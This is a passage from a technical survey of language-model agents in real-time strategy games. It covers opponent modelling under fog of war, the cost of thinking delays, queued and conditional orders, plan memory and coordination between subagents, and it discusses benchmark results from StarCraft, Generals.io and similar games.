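4. To predict the next action, the model works through the graph from the observations to the action, estimating one point at a time. It also sees examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about this opponent.

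The language model serves as the function fⱼ in each estimate Vⱼ = fⱼ(Pa(Vⱼ)), where Pa(Vⱼ) is the set of points with arrows leading to Vⱼ. In an RTS game, a chain might run from "no second base" to "plans an early attack" to "sends an army at five minutes".

Cao and colleagues tested SOM with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but not in an RTS game. In a game where each player picks a number and tries to match 80% of the group's average, SOM won 53% of the time on average across several types of opponent, compared with 45% for the best alternative. In an auction game where players bid for water to survive, it lasted an average of 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative. It also won more often than the alternatives in Undercover, a word game with hidden roles.

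They then added the parts of the method one at a time in the number game. The model alone won 4% of the time. It won 19% with arrows only from observations to actions, 51% with intermediate points added, and 61% with the full method. Thinking about the opponent's reasons seems to help much more than connecting observations directly to actions, although adding the intermediate points lowered the average prediction error only from 30.4% to 27.1%.

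SOM would be harder to use in StarCraft II. It uses the opponent's observed actions to revise its graph and to choose which examples to save. In an RTS game, fog of war may hide the most important of those actions for minutes, so the player would have to scout to find out whether a prediction was right. SOM also had five practice episodes before each evaluation, whereas an RTS player may meet an opponent only once. And it estimates each point in the graph separately, which may be too slow for real-time play.

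### Learning to play under fog

A program can also learn to deal with fog by playing against itself. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network this way to play Generals.io, a simpler RTS game with fog. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own cells and the ones next to them. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has, so fog hides where the enemy's soldiers are but not their total number.

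The network isn't a language model. It has about 15 million parameters and trained for seven days on four graphics processors, without data from human games. Its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A random player almost never finds the enemy base, so Straka and colleagues started with the two bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the network improved.

The program played at a superhuman level. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public server, winning 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player. It played at the game's normal speed of one move every half second, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

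The network's input includes some information that a list of visible enemies leaves out, such as the remembered location of the enemy base, once the player has seen it, and the enemy's land and army totals for the last 512 turns. If the enemy's land total stops growing, for example, the enemy may be gathering soldiers for an attack.

Straka and colleagues also found signs of something like a belief state inside the network. One of its attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on, tends to focus on the likely location of the enemy base. The researchers divided the map into 64 patches and compared the patch this head focused on most with the base's true location over 2,048 games.

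| Stage of the game | On the correct patch | Within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, base still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the base | 94% | 99% |

A random guess would be on the correct patch 1.6% of the time and within one patch 12% of the time.

In one game, the head's focus narrowed between turns 44 and 55, although the player saw nothing new of the enemy. Straka and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the lack of an attack as evidence that the enemy didn't start nearby, because a nearby enemy could already have arrived. That would be the same kind of inference as the one from the missing second base. They haven't shown that the head affects the network's moves, so it may reflect information that the network doesn't use to choose them.

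Human.exe, an earlier rule-based program for Generals.io, uses an explicit, hand-written belief state. It tracks armies that have entered the fog and estimates the location of the enemy base from the scoreboard and from where armies reappear. It still lost all 13 of its rated games against the new program. The two programs differ in much more than how they handle fog, but the result fits the evidence from RTSGameBench that a player also has to know how to use a good estimate.

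The network trained by self-play learned only one game, which had simple rules, no tech tree and a fast simulator that could run tens of millions of turns per second. It can't play StarCraft II or explain its moves. A language model can start playing a new game from a written description, but the models in these experiments hadn't played millions of games in which ignoring the fog led to a loss.

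## Time spent thinking while the game runs

The Generals.io program picks a move every half second. A large language model can take half a minute to answer. If the game doesn't pause while the model answers, the opponent keeps building and moving, so the model's order is based on a situation that has since changed.

### How an order ages

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish two delays. If the harness reads the game at time tᵒ, the answer comes back at tʳ and the order takes effect at tᵃ, then:

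response latency = tʳ − tᵒ

action age = tᵃ − tᵒ

The action age can be longer, because an answer may have to wait for the next game update. The result depends on the state at tᵃ, but the model saw only the state at tᵒ. In one game of Snake, where the player steers a snake around a grid, a model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it saw. Its answer took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had moved further down by the time it turned, and it hit a deadly obstacle.

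*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that a real-time game generally applies whatever action the player has submitted by each frame. If there is none, it applies a default, which is typically to do nothing. Missing a frame does less harm in StarCraft II, because workers keep mining and soldiers continue with their last order. But a Gateway that finishes a Zealot stands idle until the next order, and the longer the delay, the more spare supply the player needs when ordering a new Pylon.

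Suppose the enemy has four Gateways making Zealots continuously, and the player has 26 workers, who collect about 1,600 resources per minute. The table shows what happens in the game while a model produces one answer. The JEV and GPT-6 Astra times are medians from *JEV-Star*, and the others are averages that Park and colleagues measured.

| Model | Time to answer | Game updates | New enemy Zealots | Resources the player collects |
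|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.42 s | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 s | 439 | 3 | 520 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 s | 618 | 4 | 740 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 2,222 | 15 | 2,650 |

The cost of a delay depends on how quickly the situation changes. As a rough model, suppose a correct decision stays correct for τ seconds on average and is equally likely to become wrong at any moment. If q(L) is the chance that a decision is correct after L seconds of thought, the chance that it is still correct on arrival is:

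q(L) × e^(−L/τ)

The same model can be fast enough to plan an economy but far too slow to command a battle. If a choice of technology stays correct for five minutes on average (τ = 300 seconds), 91% of correct choices are still correct after a 27.6-second delay. In a fight where τ is five seconds, 0.4% are still correct after that delay, compared with 92% after JEV's delay. Another second of thought is worthwhile only if it increases q by a proportion greater than 1/τ, which is 0.3% for the technology and 20% for the fight.

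Park and colleagues ran their StarCraft II task without pausing the game while the models thought. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had won every paused match and GPT-4o-mini had won three quarters of them, but all three lost every match without pauses. Against an easier opponent, all three won every paused match, but only GPT-4o kept winning without pauses. GPT-4o-mini answered faster than GPT-4o and still lost, so speed alone wasn't enough. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the samples are very small.

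### The same war game with and without turns

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions with many more models. The models played STAR, a war game on a grid of 15 by 15 hexagons, with fog of war and terrain that affects movement and defence. Two models command identical armies, and each tries to destroy the other's. Neither can produce new units, so the game tests tactics and not economic planning.

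In the turn-based version, each model can think for as long as it likes. In the real-time version, each model repeatedly reads the current state and sends orders while the other does the same. Marches take time in proportion to their length, and attacks briefly lock the unit. Fourteen models played the first version and eighteen the second, with every model meeting every other. Nine models played both:

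| Model | Matches won with turns | Matches won in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell from first of the nine models to eighth, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which does not, rose from eighth to second. The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse).

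The win rates aren't strictly comparable, because the other opponents differed. Many of the turn-based rates are also multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests about one match per pair of models. Chance could easily swap adjacent models in the table, but it is unlikely to explain Kimi-K2-Thinking's fall.

The number of actions per match points to the cause. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct took 492, its Thinking version took 95, and Qwen3-32B took 43. The faster Instruct version also made errors in more of its calls to the game, 31% compared with 19% for the Thinking version. Even if every error wasted an action, the Instruct version would still have taken about 340 successful actions per match, compared with 77 for the Thinking version.

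A model's speed depends partly on the computers that run it. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's lead in real time to highly optimized servers, which let it reason without a long wait. Faster servers could therefore change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

### Brood War Bench

Ben Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* tested newer models in an actual RTS game, Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original StarCraft. The models played one another through coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Grok), which are programs that let a model run commands on a computer. The game kept running while the models thought. Swerdlow's own company, Freestyle, powered the project, according to the project's page.

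Swerdlow reports 171 matches, and each system on the published leaderboard played 18, which is consistent with 19 systems each playing every other system once. A system is a model at a particular effort setting, and a higher setting lets the model reason for longer before it acts.

Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level, and that a beginner who attacked early with Photon Cannons would have won every match, though the report includes no matches against people to confirm this. Part of the weakness came from subagents that didn't share their plans, but much of it came from having to play in real time. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking.

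Codex often sent a Probe across the map to harass the enemy's workers. This did little damage by itself, but the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds thinking about the Probe while doing nothing else. Conventional programs in StarCraft competitions have 55 milliseconds to act, according to Maastricht University's *StarCraft*.

In the most extreme case, Grok 4.6 at its highest effort issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never made a combat unit. Long reasoning doesn't fully explain this. The run logged 11,138 reasoning tokens, which would take about three minutes to generate at 64 tokens per second, a rate that *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as realistic. Unless the log is incomplete or the server was very slow, the agent spent most of the match neither reasoning nor acting. Swerdlow likewise describes Grok as failing to keep observing and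 acting during its matches.

### What the effort settings show

The leaderboard's top ten includes all three settings of GPT-6 Astra and of GPT-5.6 Sol. The third column gives a 95% confidence interval for each entry's true win rate.

| Model and effort | Record | Compatible win rates | Actions per minute | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 18–0 | 81–100% | 12.6 | $10.54 |
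| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 65–99% | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 59–96% | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 52–94% | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 47–90% | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 41–87% | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 41–87% | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 11–7 | 36–83% | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 26–74% | 23.8 | $0.42 |
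| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest | 9–9 | 26–74% | 15.8 | $2.10 |

Most of these ranges overlap heavily. Two equally good systems would produce a gap as large as the one between third and tenth place about 7% of the time. Astra at its highest effort differs more clearly from the bottom of the table, but 18 matches are too few to distinguish it from Astra at low effort, because a gap as large as the one between them would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

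The comparison between Astra's effort settings is even weaker than it looks. If each pair met once, three of Astra's six losses came from matches between its own settings. Astra then lost only three of 48 matches against other models: none at the highest effort, at most one at medium, and two or three at low. These results are strong evidence that Astra was better than the other models, but very little evidence about the effect of effort.

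Swerdlow suggests that time lost to thinking may explain why some lower effort settings did better. Sol won 12, 13 and 11 matches at low, medium and highest effort, which is consistent with that explanation but also with effort having no effect. Both models acted less often at higher effort, and each match cost about half as much or less, probably because the harness sent fewer requests.

### Other tests with the clock running

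Tests from October 2026 include other recent models, though in simpler games. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to answer, with JEV in six arcade games. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each answer. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and JEV averaged 13.5. Some fast models also did badly, as the ten that answered in under a second had averages ranging from 1.7 to 16.6.

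Tang and colleagues gave 12 models 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites, such as winning an auction before it closes. The best success rate with the clock running was 44%. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 70% in paused tasks to 14% with the clock running. In paused tasks, more reasoning effort helped all six models they tested for this. With the clock running, its effect was mixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 16% to 8%, a difference of about four tasks.

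They also examined 2,326 failed attempts and attributed 41% mainly to timing. In 19% of the failures the model didn't adjust its reasoning to the time available, in 13% it misjudged whether to act or wait, and in 9% it missed a change in the situation. In one board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but kept checking the coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds. The other 59% had other causes, including misunderstood tasks and faulty clicks, so answering instantly wouldn't prevent every failure.

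### Queued orders

TextStarCraft II keeps a queue of orders to carry out while the model thinks about the next batch. If the answer takes L seconds and the harness carries out one order every d seconds, the age of order number i is:

L + (i − 1)d

A queue of orders keeps the player acting while the model prepares its next answer, but the later orders rely on older information. If the model takes 10 seconds to answer and the game then carries out one order every two seconds, the first of five orders is based on information that is 10 seconds old when the order takes effect, and the last on information that is 18 seconds old.

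Queues should work best when the model can predict what will happen. In Pan and colleagues' version of Flappy Bird, a game about flapping a bird's wings at the right times to pass between pipes, the model schedules the flaps in advance. This was the only one of the six games in which JEV scored no worse with the clock running. Pan and colleagues suggest the schedule as a possible reason but didn't test it separately. Queues may help less in an RTS game, where the opponent is harder to predict than the pipes in Flappy Bird.

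An order can stay useful for longer if it includes a condition. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tests a system in the shooting game Doom in which a slow process sets a course of action, such as turning right until the player is aiming at the rightmost enemy, and a faster routine chooses the action for each frame. The "until" condition lets the routine respond to an enemy that has moved since the slow process last checked the game. This system reacted much faster than an agent that used the same model to reason before each action.

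### Fast reflexes and smaller models

SwarmBrain's state machines handle emergencies between the planner's outputs. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, use a similar arrangement for simulated rescue tasks. They advance the simulator by the number of frames that the model's thinking would have taken. The agent immediately carries out a stored plan, while a slower process checks for changes and corrects the plan. Such reflexes take almost no time, but they can respond only to situations prepared for in advance.

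A smaller language model is more flexible than a script and usually faster than a large model. The small Qwen model in TextStarCraft II could keep up with people in real time, though mostly by mass-producing Stalkers. But smaller models don't always do better in real time. In STAR, Qwen3-14B won more often than Qwen3-8B.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) presents AgileThinker, a system in which one process reasons at length while another uses that unfinished reasoning to act in time. AgileThinker consistently beat agents that used only one of the two methods as the games became harder and faster.

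*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model in Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. AgileThinker helped the model less than training it in games that kept running while it reasoned. The training method also gives the model new observations while it is still reasoning and gradually raises the time pressure. In Snake at the highest pressure, a model trained only in paused games earned 2% of the possible reward on familiar tasks, while one trained with the full method earned 85%. On an unfamiliar task, the figures were 1% and 60%. This training requires access to the model's parameters and many practice games, which are far slower and more expensive to run in StarCraft II than in Snake.

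Pan and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studies JEV's failures, tests corrections in paused games and writes short instructions, such as telling JEV to release the jump button before jumping again. JEV then plays alone. Two rounds raised its average from 13.5 to 24.2 points, so GPT-6.1-sol's slow reasoning helped without delaying any moves. The instructions can't help with a problem that first appears during the match.

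### Shorter observations

Language models also take longer to answer when they have more text to read. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes SEMA, a StarCraft II system that removes part of the observation before each decision to reduce this delay.

The full observation has 105 attributes, such as the amount of minerals or the number of Zealots. A language model first reduces these to 33. SEMA then links attributes whose values changed together since the last decision. If attributes i and j changed by Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the strength of their link before scaling is:

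|ΔᵢΔⱼ| × ln(1 + |ΔᵢΔⱼ|)

SEMA calculates how much removing each attribute would change the structural entropy of this network, a measure of how much information the pattern of links contains. It then drops the attributes whose removal would change the entropy least, up to a fixed number.

In full matches, SEMA used about 2,900 tokens per decision, compared with about 15,000 for TextStarCraft II. It answered in 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, while the other language-model systems took about 1.5 to 2.0. Ma and colleagues report that the slower systems often gave orders involving units that had already died or moved.

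SEMA won 94% to 100% of its full matches, but those matches were all against levels 1 and 2 of the built-in opponent. GPT-3.5 with the detailed prompt had already won every match at those levels in TextStarCraft II, so SEMA's results can't show whether shorter observations help against a strong opponent.

Removing parts of the system gives better evidence. The table shows win rates and response times in two small battles and one full match.

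| Version | 3 Marines against 3 | 8 Marines against 8 | Full match, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88%, 0.5 s | 70%, 0.5 s | 100%, 0.8 s |
| Without shortened observations | 50%, 1.4 s | 60%, 1.4 s | 75%, 2.1 s |
| Without lessons from earlier matches | 47%, 0.5 s | 52%, 0.6 s | 72%, 0.7 s |

Longer observations made the system slower and less successful. They also gave the model more irrelevant text to process, so the delay may not have caused the lower win rates. Testing short observations with an artificial delay would separate the two effects. Removing the lessons from earlier matches did at least as much harm but barely changed the system's speed.

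In SEMA's formula, an attribute that hasn't changed has Δ = 0, so all its links have zero strength and it becomes a candidate for removal. But a remembered enemy base that hasn't changed for three minutes could still be the most important fact in the observation.

### JEV-Star: a fast model with a slow planner

Of these systems, *JEV-Star* reports the best results against StarCraft II's built-in opponent while the game keeps running. JEV chooses an action at most once per second. If a new plan from GPT-6 Astra fails or arrives late, the previous plan stays in effect.

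The four wins lasted 53 minutes in total, and GPT-6 Astra answered 62 times, or about once every 51 seconds. Its median answer time was 27.6 seconds, so a typical plan relied on observations that were about 28 seconds old when it took effect and nearly 80 seconds old when the next plan replaced it. This delay was tolerable because the plans mostly set goals and conditions, while JEV chose each action from a fresh observation.

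JEV's match without a planner shows that a player making fast decisions can still fail to save for an expensive building. Over 20 minutes against the level 2 opponent, JEV never built a second base and didn't win. A second base requires a Nexus, which costs 400 minerals, but JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 when it made a decision. The harness offered only affordable actions, so a Nexus was never among JEV's options.

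With the planner, the harness can set money aside. At 1:34 in one of the level 7 wins, GPT-6 Astra planned a second base at around 19 workers. The harness held back less important purchases until the player had 400 minerals, and JEV ordered the Nexus at 2:57, with 22 workers. JEV made that decision in 0.39 seconds, but saving the minerals had taken more than a minute.

The planner also made attacks steadier. Without it, JEV ordered six attacks and called off five of them within two seconds. In the four wins, the harness enforced a minimum commitment to each attack or retreat, and no attack was called off within two seconds.

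JEV chose to wait in 68% of its decisions during the wins. The other decisions came to about 17 actions per minute, within the range of the top ten systems in Brood War Bench. However, one action can do much more in *JEV-Star*, where scripts turned a single attack command into orders for 24 units. Frequent decisions also let the system act at the right moment.

The models cost an average of $3.71 per win, of which the planner accounted for $3.56. The match without a planner cost $0.11. Ma and colleagues caution that they improved the list of actions and their execution between the two versions, and that the opponents differed. The planner's own contribution is therefore unknown. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra without JEV, a test that would have shown how much the fast model added.

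In the small battles, the game paused for every decision, so faster thinking would not have fixed these mistakes. In 930 decisions, a unit was waiting for its weapon to reload, had a close-range enemy nearby and could step away. The unit kept attacking in 794 of them and moved to a safer distance in only 63.

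## Keeping a plan over a whole match and across several agents

The harness in *JEV-Star* stopped the fast model from calling off an attack moments after ordering it and kept each plan in force until the planner wrote the next one. Such rules guard against plan loss, where a model drops a plan when queried again, even though nothing has gone wrong with the plan. They also risk plan fixation, where a player continues with a plan after events have shown it won't work.

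### How often to reconsider

Suppose a Protoss player could win with either Carriers or a ground army, and a model with no record of its earlier answers picks Carriers with a probability of 90% at each query. The chance that it picks Carriers in all N queries is 0.9ᴺ. Carriers need a long chain of expensive buildings, so one switch to ground units can waste minutes of saving.

Querying the model less often protects the plan, but it also delays the discovery that the plan has failed. If the model reconsiders every Δ seconds, and the event that refutes the plan is equally likely at any moment, the player follows a refuted plan for Δ/2 on average. Over 12 minutes of play, these invented numbers give:

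| Time between queries | Queries | Chance of keeping the plan throughout | Average time on a refuted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 72 | 0.05% | 5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 12 | 28% | 30 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 66% | 90 seconds |

A harness can improve on every row by showing the model its previous choice, and by querying it early when something important changes. The model should then switch plans only if

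V(new plan) − V(old plan) > m

V is the estimated chance of winning from the current position, including whatever the player has already built. The margin m allows for errors in the estimates, which would otherwise make the model keep switching plans. If the model never recalculates V, it stays with the same plan even when the position changes.

Several harnesses never recalculate parts of the plan. The 190-supply rule in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt* ruled out an earlier attack even if the enemy was weak. TextStarCraft II and SwarmBrain carry out queued orders even when the reason for them no longer applies.

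### What carries over to the next query

Each call to a language model is stateless, so a plan carries over from one call to the next only if the harness puts it into the next prompt. In Chain of Summarization, the model reasons about a summary of recent observations. The summary can show that a Stargate, the building that produces Protoss aircraft, is under construction, but it doesn't record why the model ordered it.

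Including the full history would preserve the reasons but make the prompt very long. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) reports an average of 518,000 tokens per match for Chain of Summarization with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts 128,000 at once. Much of that total comes from repeating the same instructions at every call. Newer models accept far more text, but a long prompt can still make the few facts that matter hard to pick out. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why models allocate resources badly in a turn-based game modelled on Civilization, where the description of a single late turn exceeds 15,000 tokens.

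Summaries help, but less than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues added Chain of Summarization to Qwen3-8B, with and without StarWM's predictions, and ran 20 matches per version at level 7.

| Version | Wins | Time in a supply block | Valid actions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 59% | 25% | 2.0 s |
| With summaries | 2 | 31% | 54% | 6.3 s |
| With StarWM | 4 | 6% | 82% | 11.6 s |
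| With both | 7 | 6% | 83% | 14.9 s |

The summaries roughly halved the time spent in a supply block but didn't improve the ratio of enemy losses to the player's own. The difference between zero and seven wins is too large to plausibly be luck, though the smaller steps in between could be luck.

### Copying decisions from won matches

Wu and Hu use the term "strategic drift" for plan loss, in which each decision makes sense at the time but the decisions together follow no consistent strategy. They published their study in August 2026, after presenting an earlier version at a 2025 workshop, but its results cover only models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini).

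Their system, EpicStar, plays Protoss against Zerg in an adapted version of TextStarCraft II. Its long-term memory doesn't come from the language model's own matches. A rule-based program played 20 matches at levels 6 and 7, and Wu and Hu stored 4,592 moments from five of its wins. Each entry contains the game time, the observation and the action that the program took. EpicStar then plays as follows:

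1. It looks up the stored entries for the current game time.
2. It compares each stored observation with the present one by counting the items that differ (D₁) and the values that differ (D₂). After scaling both counts to run from 0 to 1, it calculates the distance 0.5D₁ + 0.5D₂.
3. It retrieves the three closest entries and takes an action from them.
4. At intervals, it asks the language model for new orders and puts them in a queue. The prompt includes a few earlier observations from the same match and a description of the strategy behind the retrieved entries.
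5. If the retrieved action is empty, it carries out the next order in the queue.

The system thus relies first on stored matches and uses the model for what they don't cover. The table compares its win rates with those of Chain of Summarization, which has no memory of other matches.

| Model | Level 5, no such memory | Level 5, EpicStar | Level 6, no such memory | Level 6, EpicStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
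| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 57.5% | 8.3% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 67.5% | not tested | 30% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 65% | not tested | 27.5% |

Each EpicStar result comes from 40 matches, or 20 with GPT-4. EpicStar did better in every comparison using the same model, but each gain is small enough to be luck. GPT-4, for example, won 15 of 20 matches with EpicStar and 12 of 20 without it. Wu and Hu also took the no-memory figures from Ma and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those matches, so other conditions may have differed. The saving in tokens is much clearer. EpicStar used about 75,000 per match, a seventh of what Chain of Summarization used.

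Another test raises doubts about how much the language model contributed. Wu and Hu switched off step 4, the only way for the model's orders to reach the game in their published algorithm. Without that step, the system still won 24 of 40 matches at level 5 and 7 of 40 at level 6, compared with 27 and 12 for the full system. Replaying a scripted player's actions therefore did as well at level 5 as GPT-4 with Chain of Summarization.

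The technology figures show the same pattern. At level 5, EpicStar completed about 25% of the available technologies with all four models, and 26% with step 4 off. Under Chain of Summarization, GPT-3.5 completed 45% and GPT-4 35%. The stored matches seem to have set EpicStar's strategy regardless of the model. That may well prevent drift, but Wu and Hu did not measure how often plans changed, so drift remains an explanation they did not observe directly.

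EpicStar is also vulnerable to plan fixation. It retrieves the closest entries even when they barely resemble the current match, and with only five stored wins it can't have many candidates for any given moment. At level 6, the version with GPT-4o-mini won one match in eight against opponents who rushed and one in eight against those who timed an attack, but 7 of 16 against opponents who concentrated on their economy or on aircraft. Any weak player struggles against early attacks, so these results don't prove that EpicStar kept following its stored openings when it should have changed plan. Wu and Hu say that such systems need a better way to detect when a memory no longer applies.

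### A state machine written in words

*Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (Qi, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes MASMP, a system that stores the plan itself. MASMP runs in LLM-PySC2, and scripts control the units and place the buildings. The prompt describes a state machine in ordinary language, with tactical states such as "aggressive" and "defensive", conditions for moving between them, and the actions for each state. It also contains a behaviour tree for carrying out those actions and separate rules for particular situations.

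Besides the observation oₜ and the prompt, MASMP gives the model a memory M. The model writes down its strategy zₜ, such as the current tactic and the unit to produce first, along with its action aₜ:

(zₜ, aₜ) ~ LLM(oₜ, Mₜ₋₁, prompt),  Mₜ = Update(Mₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The harness uses a text search to find the strategy in the model's answer and stores it for the next call. If the answer contains no strategy, the harness keeps the previous one, so the model can't lose its plan by leaving it out.

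The conditions for leaving a state help keep the model from fixating on one tactic. In one match, the model switched from defence to attack at step 75, when its army had become stronger than the enemy's. It kept attacking at step 76, then retreated at step 77 when it saw enemy reinforcements, and its army survived. Without the stored tactic, the model might still have retreated, but it would have had to decide again at step 76 whether to attack.

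With DeepSeek-V3, MASMP won every match at levels 1 to 5, 80% at level 6 and 60% at level 7. The baseline won no matches at level 6 or 7. Qi and colleagues call level 7 the hardest built-in opponent, although there are three cheating levels above it. They don't give the number of matches in their description of the experiment, so it's unclear how precise these figures are.

MASMP also reduced the mass production of Zealots that Li and colleagues had seen in LLM-PySC2. Seven minutes into a match, it had produced an average of 18.3 advanced units (40% of about 46 units), compared with 8.4 (20% of about 43) for the baseline. Storing the choice of a priority unit presumably kept money available for the advanced units, which are more expensive.

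Qi and colleagues didn't test the state machine and the memory separately, so how much the memory adds is unknown. The state machine contains a lot of human advice about when to attack and what to build, and *Hierarchical Expert Prompt* had already shown that such advice can raise win rates considerably without strategic memory.

### Removing memory, replanning and follow-up orders

Kim and colleagues did remove such parts one at a time, with Gemini 3.7 Flash in RTSGameBench. Before each decision, their agent makes a separate call that merges the events since the last decision, S, into a long-term record, L, and picks out what matters now, m:

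(mₜ, Lₜ) = VLM(Sₜ, Lₜ₋₁)

A VLM (vision-language model) accepts images as well as text, but this call uses only text. The next call takes m as part of its input and chooses the orders.

Each group of units follows its conditional orders between scheduled decisions. The conditions can refer only to the group's own situation, so a group can't react when another group fails. Certain critical events therefore trigger replanning, an extra decision before the next scheduled one.

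The table gives results for 30 duels per version against the level 2 opponent. Army strength and enemies destroyed are shares relative to the opponent, where 0.5 means the two sides are even.

| Version | Win rate | Army strength | Enemies destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Without replanning | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Without memory | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Without conditional follow-up orders | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
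| Without groups | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Removing the groups also removes replanning and follow-up orders, which depend on them. Without memory, the agent built an army almost as strong as before but destroyed far less with it.

Removing follow-up orders or groups reduced wins by too much to put down to chance. Removing memory led to seven fewer wins in 30 matches, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten, and removing replanning led to only three fewer. Replanning may matter less here because the follow-up orders already cover some emergencies.

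SAGA uses similar interruptions in its Civilization-style game. The system normally sets new goals every six turns, but it sets them immediately if enemy soldiers appear within four tiles of a city, a city falls or the player meets a new opponent. After an emergency, it waits five turns before it can declare another, which prevents constant changes of plan. Jin and colleagues report that without these interruptions, the planner keeps ordering expansion while the enemy is attacking.

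### Agents that command separate parts

Dividing the work gives each agent less to read, but the agents then have to share the plan with one another. In LLM-PySC2, they do so through messages in ordinary language. Li and colleagues found that these messages contained many incorrect or irrelevant statements, and that the agents receiving them tended to trust them unconditionally.

For example, in the match with 20 Zealots and 3,230 unspent minerals, the Commander, which directs the army, asked for more Zealots to support its attack. The Developer, which trains the units, ordered two more and reported that it was doing so. It had information showing that better units were available, but it didn't pass this on to the Commander. Each agent acted reasonably if the other was right. The reply contained only agreement, so the Commander had no reason to reconsider its request.

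A questionable instruction also played a part when two Zealots attacked a whole army. The agent leading them wrote that the Commander had told it to keep up the pressure on an enemy worker. The printed observation doesn't include that message, so the agent may have misremembered or invented it. Either way, it gave the supposed instruction more weight than the nine Stalkers in its own report. In a third case, Disruptors, units that fire a slow but powerful explosive, retreated from a battle before firing.

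Newer models have had the same trouble. In Brood War Bench, Swerdlow noticed that Codex often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control. The subagents exchanged little information, so the army agent sent each new unit straight into an attack while the others were planning a larger force.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which every unit can shoot at once, shows how much attackers lose by arriving separately. If A units fight B equally good units and A is larger than B, A's side wins with √(A² − B²) units left. Ten attackers that arrive together fight ten defenders on even terms. If they arrive one at a time, each reduces the square of the defenders' number by only 1, so when all ten attackers have died, the defenders have √(100 − 10), or about 9.5, units left.

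Swerdlow found that Codex planned its attacks much better and got its subagents to work together in matches where a person helped direct it. There are no win rates for those matches, but the observation suggests the subagents could cooperate once someone gave them a common plan.

### Three advisers and one planner

*Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) divides the work differently. In its system, HIMA, three small models each propose a plan for the whole economy and army, and a larger model turns the proposals into a single list of orders.

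Ahn and colleagues trained the small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on matches between professional players. They sorted the matches by the mix of units in the winner's army, which gave three Protoss styles: Phoenixes with Colossi, Zealots with High Templar (the casters of Psionic Storm), and Carriers with Void Rays. Each model learned one style. One round goes as follows:

1. Each adviser reads the player's own units, buildings and supply, and writes the actions for the next three minutes with a short rationale.
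2. The planner, GPT-4o-mini, also sees the visible enemy units and the results of earlier orders. It identifies where the advisers agree and disagree, and settles conflicts by comparing their reasons.
3. It sorts the chosen strategy into immediate, short-term and long-term actions, then writes the final list.
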